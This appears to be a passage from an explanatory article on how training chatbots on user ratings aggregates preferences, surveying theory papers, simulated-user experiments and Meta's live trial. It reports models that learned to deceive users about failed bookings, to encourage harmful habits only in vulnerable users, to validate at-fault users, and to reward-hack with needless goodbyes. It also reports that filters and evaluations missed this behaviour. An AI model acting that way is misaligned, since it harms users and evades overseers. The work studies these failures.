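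Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores rank answers by average utility when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer, for example when individual opinions vary randomly around each answer's average with about the same spread. Disagreements about the length of an answer might be roughly like this. Disagreement about the Pell Grant is lopsided, because many people lose a little and a few gain a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has.

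### How optimization removes the minority's answer

In the 70/30 example, the reward model still contains information about the minority, since a gap of 0.85 means that 30% disagree. Most of that information can be lost when the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores.

Developers usually maximize the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the chatbot before this stage of training. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained chatbot therefore gives A with probability σ(0.85/β).

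| Penalty β | Chance of A if 70% prefer it | Chance of A if 55% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 88% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 98% |

The chatbot reproduces the split among the raters at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it gives the minority's answer only about once in 4,800 attempts. The reward scores are identical in both cases, so a developer who checked only the reward model would not notice the difference. A light penalty also overrides the reference model. If that model gave A only 1% of the time, training at β = 0.1 would raise that to 98%.

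This isn't necessarily a mistake. If everyone cares equally, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 70% of requests, while one that reproduces the split satisfies 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The gain goes entirely to the majority, whose success rate rises from 70% to 100% while the minority's falls from 30% to 0%. Always giving B would be better overall only if each member of the minority had more than 7/3 times as much at stake as each member of the majority. In the Pell Grant example, the majority is larger, so the minority would need more than 4 times as much at stake, and the students have 10 times as much.

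A heavier penalty preserves more variety by keeping the chatbot close to the reference model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the result is a compromise between the raters' favorite and a model trained to predict text, which may not reflect anybody's wishes. If the reference model never gave the minority's answer, a heavy penalty would not make the chatbot give it.

### How far the result can fall short

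Researchers measure the loss with a ratio called distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method delivers. They usually report the worst case over all possible groups of users, so a distortion of 2 means that some group would get only half the average utility it could have had.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses A over B with probability σ(*s* × the difference in utility). A larger *s* means more consistent choices. At *s* = 5, a user whose utilities for two answers are 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but a user whose utilities differ by only 0.1 does so 62% of the time.

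Suppose 20% of users value a frank comment at 1 and a flattering one at 0, while the other 80% value the flattering comment at 0.1 and the frank one at 0. The frank comment is then worth 0.2 on average and the flattering one 0.08. But if the minority chooses the frank comment 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 38% of the time, users choose it only about half the time overall. If the provider collects comparisons among one frank comment and many flattering ones, every pair comes out about even, so the data don't show which comment is most valuable. A method that has to guess will usually pick a flattering comment, because most of them are flattering, and so provide an average value of 0.08 instead of 0.2.

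Gölz and colleagues turn this construction into a limit on every possible training method. If each user supplies one comparison, none can guarantee a distortion below

(*s*/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ)/(1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is about 2.5 at *s* = 5. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Standard training without a penalty picks the Borda winner, and its worst case at *s* = 5 lies somewhere between 2.5 and 6.4. For large *s* its worst case is at least about twice the limit. In their setting, direct preference training gives the same result as training with a reward model, so skipping the reward model would not help.

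With a penalty, the worst case for standard training grows exponentially with *s*. In Gölz and colleagues' example, a large majority loves answer C, mildly likes A and gets no value from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Almost all the comparisons in the data are between C and either A or B. Both A and B usually lose, but the minority's votes give B a slightly better record, so the reward model scores B above A. The chatbot can't simply switch to C, because the penalty keeps it close to the reference model, which hardly ever produces C. Training therefore pushes the chatbot from A towards B, an answer that almost nobody wants.

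This last result now looks less alarming than it did in 2025. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, show that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference model tends to give. They analyze a version of standard training that limits extreme reward scores. Its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible when there is no mismatch, and grows only moderately unless the mismatch is extreme. According to the paper's plain-language summary, standard training does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

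Feedback from a chatbot's own users is probably closer to the favorable case than most data, because users rate answers that the current model wrote. Ratings collected on earlier versions would fit less well. Even in the favorable case, the guarantee at *s* = 5 is no better than about 40% of the achievable utility. These figures describe the worst possible group of users, and neither paper establishes how close real users come to it.

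A guarantee about the average also allows some groups to do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that extends the best possible guarantee to each group the developer names in advance. In tests on people's coffee ratings and on ratings written by a language model, every group had lower distortion under this method than under methods that ignored groups, and the worst-off group improved substantially. Pooling therefore did measurable harm in these tests, though tastes in coffee may not resemble disagreements about chatbot answers.

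### Losses without any disagreement

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that comparisons can mislead training even if all raters agree. It treats a pretrained model as a set of problem-solving routines, called circuits, and later training as learning which circuit to use for which question. Because the model cannot tell all questions apart, it often has to use one circuit for many of them. Choosing that circuit is in effect an election, with the questions as voters and the circuits as candidates.

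One of their examples, with numbers filled in, compares three approaches on three questions. A direct approach scores 1 on the first two questions and fails on the third, totaling 2. A careful approach that double-checks its work scores 0.9 on all three, totaling 2.7. A specialized approach fails on the first two and scores 1 on the third. Raters compare the answers to each question in pairs and always pick the better one. The Borda counts are 4 for the direct approach, 3 for the careful one and 2 for the specialized one, so training selects the direct approach. The raters judged every pair correctly, but their choices do not show that the careful answer was only slightly worse than the direct one on two questions and far better on the third.

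Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any pretrained model and any training method, even perfect, unlimited comparison data leads to a large loss on some goal. The ratio between the best achievable result and the actual one grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. Gölz and colleagues' limit does not grow with the number of answers, because in their model people with weak preferences choose erratically, which reveals that their preferences are weak. The choices of perfectly consistent raters don't reveal this.

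So collecting more comparisons from users won't always help, even on questions where they want the same thing. As part of the remedy, Zhao and colleagues recommend asking people for numerical scores, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can't collect.

### Evidence on minority raters

Pooled training should make a reward model predict the minority's preferences less accurately than the majority's. In the 70/30 example, a model that knows nothing about the raters scores A above B, which is right for the majority and wrong for the minority. If the two groups agree on 80% of all pairs and the model learns everything it can, it will be right about the majority every time and about the minority 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy would be 94%, which hides the gap between the groups.

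Citing studies from 2023 and 2025, Gârbacea (2026) writes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models systematically mispredict the preferences of minority raters even when they capture the majority's well, and that the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion more than careless labeling. The paper argues for personalization and gives no figures for the size of this gap, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its importance.

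Gârbacea also reports that language models' opinions correlate up to 0.3 points more closely with those of liberal, educated, Western groups than with those of other groups. This is evidence about the language models, not the reward model, and pretraining text alone could produce the same pattern.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured what happens when training pools judgments made by conflicting standards. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful answer in the other half. They checked how often each reward model's scores matched people's judgments of helpfulness, and how often it scored a harmful answer above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

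| Data used to train the reward model | Agreement on helpfulness | Harmful answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgments only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness judgments only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both, pooled | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The pooled model was worse at judging helpfulness than the model trained on helpfulness, and it preferred harmful answers nearly seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness. This shows that a pooled reward model can apply two standards less accurately than separate models would. The experiment does not measure the disadvantage of a small group, because neither kind of judgment was in the minority. The raters' instructions were the hidden context here, and a reward model given them as input might have avoided much of the drop in performance.

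### What the voting comparison leaves out

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and voting theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that when a chatbot is trained, the possible answers are practically endless, each rater sees only a few, and the raters may not represent the users. They also note that an election produces a winner, while training produces a formula for scoring answers that nobody has rated.

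For this reason, they argue, some principles of voting theory need rewording and others may not apply at all. They see no clear equivalent of the rule that a majority's first choice must win, because a reward model doesn't choose a winner. This weakens the complaint about red and blue, but much of it still applies when the chatbot is trained with a small penalty, because the chatbot then gives the top-scoring answer almost every time, which is close to choosing a winner for each prompt. Gârbacea also accepts that Arrow's theorem, the best-known impossibility result about voting, doesn't apply directly to reward models, but still draws the lesson that every way of combining preferences favors some values over others.

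Scoring unseen answers can also produce worse rankings than the voting comparison suggests. Under Borda count, an answer that everyone prefers to another always ranks above it. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that reward training can violate this rule when the scores come from a formula with limited flexibility. The same few numbers determine the scores of many answers, so disagreements about some answers can shift the best overall fit and reverse the order of two others on which everyone agrees. The simplest version of the proof uses a much more rigid formula than a modern reward model, though later work extended it to more flexible ones.

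The strongest objection to the voting picture is that each prompt has its own "election," and prompts differ in ways that reveal what people want. A student who writes that her parents can't pay for college can get information about the Pell Grant even if most students don't want it, because most raters would probably prefer an answer that mentions the grant for prompts like hers.

How much context helps depends on how many people reveal what they need, and it can make the default worse for people with similar needs who don't. Suppose that half of the 30% who prefer B say something in their prompts that sets them apart, and nobody else does. The chatbot can learn to give those users B. Among the remaining users, 70 out of every 85 prefer A, so A's share rises from 70% to 82%, and the reward gap from 0.85 to 1.54. At β = 1, the members of the minority who reveal nothing now get their preferred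 answer 18% of the time instead of 30%. They may be the ones who most need help, such as a student who has never heard of financial aid and so doesn't think to mention money.

Training also shouldn't protect every minority preference. Some users want help with fraud, or want the chatbot to confirm that a vaccine contains a tracking device. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Borda count offers some protection because it ignores how strongly they feel. Gârbacea, who wants models to learn individual preferences, would still apply the same safety limits to everyone. But the comparison data can be identical whether 20% of raters need to know about a grant or 20% want a conspiracy theory confirmed. A provider that wants to serve the students and refuse the conspiracy theorists has to make that decision itself,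 because no voting rule can tell the two groups apart from the ratings.

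## Laboratory experiments with simulated users

The averaging and voting models take users' preferences as given and describe how training combines them. But a chatbot can also earn a good rating by flattering or deceiving the user. Testing this on real people would mean letting a chatbot give some of them bad advice, so researchers use simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person and react to the chatbot's replies.

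*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs up and thumbs down. According to a workshop version of the paper, *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback*, earlier research on training language models had documented only fairly mild sycophancy.

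### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been safety-trained. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 conversation openings, such as a nurse describing her lottery habit. In each round of training, the chatbot replied to a new set of openings, and a simulated user rated every reply from 1 to 10. The simulated user was usually a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, instructed to judge the reply from the user's point of view.

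The researchers counted the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignored the rest. They used this indirect method because the models playing users were very bad at following instructions to rate only occasionally. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which works like direct preference training but needs only single answers marked good or bad, not pairs. They repeated the process with the retrained chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

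In the first experiments, every simulated user was gameable, meaning the chatbot could win their approval with answers that harmed or deceived them. It learned to do so in all four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
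| Booking | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the chatbot's booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded, discourage it, or carry on as if nothing had gone wrong |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

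In the therapy-talk setting, a simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and suggested keeping an eye on the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the booking setting, users could not see the tool's error message and tended to give low ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. In one reply, the chatbot asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the advice setting, simulated users who did the risky thing had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the reward came later.

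Before this training, the model had mostly behaved well, except in some cases in the advice setting and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though KTO relies on chance variation in the chatbot's own replies to find better-rated answers. If some replies to a gambler are slightly more sympathetic to gambling than others and get better ratings, the next version will be more sympathetic on average. Its most sympathetic replies will then go further than any from the previous version.

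The same training also made three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, more harmful. One of them was more than three times as large as the Llama model. Some of the behavior spread from one setting to another. A chatbot trained only on advice about risky actions also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, although no simulated user had rewarded it for that.

### Harm that reaches only 2% of users

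Assuming that all users are gameable is unrealistic, especially in conversations like therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore included both gameable and non-gameable users in the therapy setting. The chatbot received notes on each user, like those a memory feature might store. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent people who made their own decisions.

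Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them from the notes and encouraged harmful habits only in them, while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of users. The rate of harm among gameable users was almost the same however rare they were.

One simulated user was a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and could barely stay awake at work. The chatbot was tested with two prompts that differed only in how the notes described him. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it urged him to take a small dose. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his three days off the drug and challenged his belief that he needed it.

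This harm differs in kind from those in the averaging and voting models, where some users' ratings moved a default that everyone shared, so the other users could at least notice the change and rate against it. Here the shared weights contain a conditional rule that 98% of users never trigger. Gameable users are harmed because training follows their own ratings, unlike the students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant, who lost out because training followed the majority's ratings.

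Average satisfaction can even rise. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 98 rate the chatbot 7 out of 10 both before and after training, while the two gameable users go from 4 to 9. The average rises from 6.94 to 7.04, which the provider would read as a small improvement. Spot checks might not help much. If one conversation in fifty were about a harmful habit, and the chatbot harmed 2% of the people having those conversations, a reviewer who read 1,000 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

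The effect is still an externality, because the chatbot responds to cues about a person, and someone who resembles the gameable raters gets the same treatment without rating anything. The cue doesn't have to relate to gullibility. In one version of the experiment, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than it had from notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. A sensible person who liked red would presumably have received the harmful advice too.

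In a post with the same title on the forum LessWrong, Williams and colleagues suggest that the number of gameable users matters more than their share. They argue by analogy with language models, which can learn to talk about Paris even if far less than 5% of their training text is about Paris. If they are right, a low percentage should not reassure a large provider much, since 2% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users would be over 18 million people.

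### When the chatbot cannot tell users apart

The chatbot needs some cue to target gameable users. Williams and colleagues also gave both kinds of user identical openings, so that only the later conversation could reveal who was gameable. Half of the users in this test were gameable. The trained chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, who did nothing to reward such behavior.

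A small calculation shows why the mix of users matters here. Suppose encouraging a bad habit raises a gameable user's rating by 6 points and lowers another user's by 3. A chatbot that can tell them apart gets the highest ratings by encouraging only the gameable users, even if there are very few. If it cannot tell them apart, encouraging everyone raises its average rating only when more than a third of users are gameable, because 6*p* has to exceed 3(1 − *p*), where *p* is the gameable share. Encouragement therefore raises the average when half of users are gameable but not when 2% are. If the other users lower their ratings by only 0.5 points, the threshold falls to about 8%.

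Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied a situation similar to this last one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, to give emotional support to simulated users, with the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation as the reward. Some of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The chatbot could not see what any user wanted. The researchers varied only the share of these validation-seekers, from 0 to 50%.

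They then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the chatbot sided with 34% of the at-fault posters without naming anything they had done wrong. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this figure. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the users raised it by 3 to 4 points, to about 50% when half of the users sought validation.

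The chatbot endorsed both at-fault and blameless authors more often than before, and the difference in how it treated the two groups did not shrink. It had become more likely to side with authors in general, but no worse at recognizing who was at fault.

Asking for honesty made little difference. Training raised the endorsement rate for at-fault authors by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they did not. Someone who asks a chatbot trained this way to be frank may therefore not get a frank answer, at least from a model this small.

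When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot learned to validate mainly the users who wanted it. It endorsed at least 96% of users who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault users less often than the original model had. This fits the theory of hidden context, in which training averages over information the model isn't given. The harm falls mainly on people who want validation if the model can tell who they are, and is spread across all users if it can't.

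The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues adapted RLVER, a published training environment in which about a quarter of the usual mix of users seek validation. With that mix, endorsement of at-fault authors who asked for honesty rose by 13 points in one run and 6 in another. Five of the six publicly released emotional-support models that the researchers could test also endorsed such authors more than the models they were built from did. But these models differed from their originals in data, rewards and training method, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

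### Why safety training and filtering fell short

Williams and colleagues looked for ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the manipulation. One was to add safety data to the training data, using two public collections of people's judgments about which answers were helpful or harmless. This reduced harm only slightly, and only in some settings, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

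They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried screening with a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm score. Another version used the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits did not add up when versions were combined.

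In therapy talk and politics, the judge identified most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned the behavior from the milder ones that remained. If a filter removes every reply above 2 on the five-point scale, but users consistently prefer replies at 1.9 to replies at 1.5, training on the remaining data still makes the chatbot more harmful, and it starts to produce replies above 2. In therapy talk, the judge eventually rejected almost all of the chatbot's conversations.

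In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm. Filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. The judge usually let this through, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions explicitly described hiding an error as deception.

A stronger judge might detect this kind of steering, but it would help less with therapy talk, where recognizing harm was not the main problem. For therapy talk, a provider might do better to have the judge check the finished chatbot's replies and block harmful ones before they reach a user. According to the LessWrong post, the judge could have caught most harmful conversations in therapy talk and politics this way.

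The developer would not have found the problem with standard tests either. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the users were gameable, there was no difference. The tests miss the harmful behavior because their questions don't contain the cues that trigger it. The researchers said they would try adding notes about a gullible user to the questions, which might reveal the behavior. Mixing in safety data made the harm harder to detect, since it improved the test scores without removing the harm.

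The standard tests also missed the change that Zhang and colleagues found, although it affected everyone. One test counted any warm reply as validating, even if it told the author what they had done wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at-fault and blameless authors separately and including explicit requests for honesty.

Reading the model's written reasoning did not reliably reveal manipulation. When Williams and colleagues asked one trained model to explain its aims before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though a few explanations openly mentioned manipulation. In one test, the prompt said thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from methamphetamine, and the model still reasoned that taking it was in the user's interest. The researchers caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers.

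### Polite thanks mistaken for success

Training on feedback can also fail because the developer misreads what a user meant, even when the model has done nothing to win approval. This is a particular risk when the developer has to infer users' satisfaction from what they write next rather than from a button they press.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested the problem with a small assistant, based on Qwen3-0.6B, that worked by day and trained overnight. Each day it did 30 tasks in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted after each one. A judge then decided which attempts were good enough to train on. Each morning the assistant took an exam of 50 other shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100. Its starting score was about 13.

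In the first experiment the users reacted plainly to the result, and only the judge varied.

| What decided which attempts to train on | Average exam score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's explicit verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The assistant's own judgment | 27 |
| The assistant's own judgment, with the user's words | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

Kongsilp then built a separate model that read the user's reaction without access to the result. A later experiment paired the model's second version with more realistic users, who were sometimes vague or politely thanked the assistant and gave up. Two of the five runs reached scores of 55 and 57 after 14 days, close to the 62 from training on true outcomes. In the other three, the score fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

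In each of the three collapsed runs, the reader had mistaken one to three attempts for successes when the user had politely given up. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The assistant bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the highest possible score, so the assistant trained on the failed attempt. After training on failures like this, it largely stopped buying things, so almost any attempt it trained on later was a failure too.

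The next version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognized only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of five runs with this version scored between 53 and 60 after 14 days, while the fifth collapsed after training on a single give-up. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts. Kongsilp could not explain this decline.

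Careful reading cannot help when users don't know what happened. In a separate customer service experiment, customers could not see the database that recorded whether the assistant had done what they asked. They often thanked it sincerely for failed work, and 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. A larger assistant, with 1.7 billion weights, completed 4% of its exam tasks after training, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so misplaced thanks probably account for only part of the fall. In the booking setting of Williams and colleagues' experiment, users also rewarded a false report that they could not check.

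Kongsilp's assistant serves one person, so its collapse harms nobody else. A pooled update might be less fragile. The assistant learned from at most six attempts on its first night, so one misreading could make up a large part of its training, whereas an isolated misreading among thousands of conversations would have little effect. But pooling doesn't remove a mistake that recurs across users. If a reader mistakes 15.8% of polite give-ups for successes, collecting more conversations leaves that percentage the same and adds more mislabeled failures to the training data.

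The experiments are also narrow, because almost all the shopping assistant learned or lost was the habit of completing a purchase. Kongsilp designed the shoppers and then improved the reader after seeing how they had misled it. The reader's new labelling guide included an example much like the loafer reaction. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its funder, the company Decentralized Science, owns the code and data.

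### From simulated users to real ones

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic. Their booking tool consistently fails, and the risky choices in the advice setting lead to good experiences and better ratings. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge from training on user feedback, and did not try to estimate how often it does. The 2% result makes realism less important to their case, because only a small minority of real users would have to resemble the gameable ones.

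A minority of users will probably reward bad answers, because people like to have their opinions confirmed, rate an answer before its consequences appear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Some users may also give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from users without special access was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

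Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence that the training caused the behavior, because those platforms may also attract different users and apply different safeguards.

A simulated user may be easier to exploit than a person, because a chatbot can learn the habits of the model playing the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this user-simulator hacking. When its researchers trained agents with a very predictable simulated user, the agents' rewards rose higher and faster, but performance dropped when a different model played the user. Some of the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments might likewise have worked only on Llama's imitation of a person. Zhang and colleagues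 warn that their effect depends on a simulator that rewards validation, and that other simulators may reward it less.

Simulations can also easily miss patterns in how real people rate replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, found that people often skip the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and press it at the end of a conversation, while exchanging thanks and goodbyes. As a result, a model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings scored long answers above useful questions and gave high scores to flattery. The team chose not to train its chatbot directly on these predictions and uses them only to help rank candidate answers. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments rated every reply, so those experiments could not have revealed this problem.

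The chatbots in these experiments were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A larger model might be better at recognizing gameable users, but its safety training might also be harder to undo. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

Simulation is better suited to finding causes than to measuring how common a problem is. Zhang and colleagues could raise the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% and keep everything else the same, which no provider can do with its real users. Williams and colleagues could follow a chatbot until it recommended methamphetamine, with no real person at risk. Both experiments identify behavior that a provider should test for, but neither can show how many real users encounter it. That requires evidence from people using a deployed chatbot, such as Meta's trial.

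## Live trials on chatbots and coding tools in use

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, to write replies that get more heart emoji reactions from users. They then tested the retrained versions on Meta AI's users, so their trial is direct evidence of how a reaction few people give can change the replies everyone gets.

### How Meta trained its chatbot on hearts

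Users add a heart by pressing and holding a reply, and only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts better predicted who would keep using the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a new user marked with a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The replies may not have caused people to return, since people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

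The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, using a million replies from real conversations. They included 100,000 replies with hearts, a hundred times the normal share, to give the model enough examples to learn from. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most people who like a reply probably don't mark it.

The reward model predicted hearts well. The researchers used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions. A provider could use such a model to catch an unpopular update before releasing it. But the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

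In the last step, the researchers trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. The score combined predicted hearts with ratings for helpfulness and safety from two other reward models, which were trained on paid raters' judgments. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

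### What the extra hearts cost

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

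The share of prompts that led to a heart rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The larger increase was from 0.1% to 0.128% of prompts.

The 28% increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37%. The interval for the moderate version runs from below 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues calculated both intervals as if every prompt were independent, but Meta randomized users, and each user may send many prompts. If some people give hearts far more often than others, the true intervals are wider, and the moderate version's gain might be due to chance.

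Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between helpfulness scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that paid raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, if the gap were the same on every prompt. They would prefer it to the moderate version's answer about 52% of the time. The loss was therefore modest, at least by the standards of the raters whose judgments trained the helpfulness model.

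The clearest side effect was an increase in goodbyes. Users often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. "Bye" appeared in about 20,800 more replies per million from the aggressive version than from the baseline. If each of these replies was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would have produced only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone the researchers found in the new replies.

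Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Losing some of these questions, such as "How can I help you further?", matters little. But when one user said their day was going badly, the baseline ended by asking what was on their mind, while a version trained on hearts ended with reassurance and a list of resources.

Han and colleagues call the unnecessary goodbyes reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They saw it clearly only in the aggressive version. Yet in one of their examples comparing the baseline with the moderate version, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting. A less aggressive weight reduced the problem but may not have eliminated it.

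### Who gave the hearts and who got the new replies

Users gave hearts mostly in a few kinds of conversation, including bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. The largest increases in the trial came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Many people in those conversations evidently liked the new replies, which is a real benefit even if it doesn't appear in a helpfulness score.

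The change in behavior extended beyond those conversations. A sentiment classifier, which rates how positive a text is, rated the tone as more positive overall, although Han and colleagues don't break this result down by topic. The goodbyes are better evidence of a spillover, because training had spread a habit that suited the end of a friendly chat to users who had shown no sign of leaving. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish several times in a row, and the chatbot said goodbye each time.

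Han and colleagues do not report how the retrained versions affected people who never react, who may have enjoyed the cheerfulness, disliked it or barely noticed it. Because Meta assigned users at random, it could have compared how often people with no history of giving hearts returned to each version. The paper also gives no live results on thumbs-down, accuracy or retention, although the link with retention was one reason for choosing hearts. An average rate of hearts also could not reveal serious harm to a few people, such as the 2% of users whom the chatbot targeted in one simulation.

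The researchers suggest limiting the goodbyes by rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. A farewell would then earn a reward when the user was leaving but not in reply to a greeting. They left this for future work.

### Benefits that reached other users

Meta had an earlier success with user feedback on BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that it put on a public website in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes how three months of conversations and ratings were used to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. About 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and those who disliked a reply could say why, for example that it was off topic.

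Users' ratings were informative but unreliable. Paid crowdworkers said that 90% of the replies users had liked were good, compared with 83% of unrated replies. But they also said that 38% of the replies users had marked as off topic were good, as were 53% of those marked as nonsensical. In about 30% of conversations, people sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot.

The researchers trained one reward model on 94,428 user ratings and another on 22,928 crowdworker judgments. The first correctly classified 80.7% of test replies and the second 88.8%, with about a quarter as much data. Crowdworkers had also labelled the test replies, which gave the second model an advantage. A model trained on both sources reached 89.2% after the researchers discarded ratings from users who often disagreed with the reward model's predictions. That step removes trolls, but it could also remove sincere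 people with unusual tastes.

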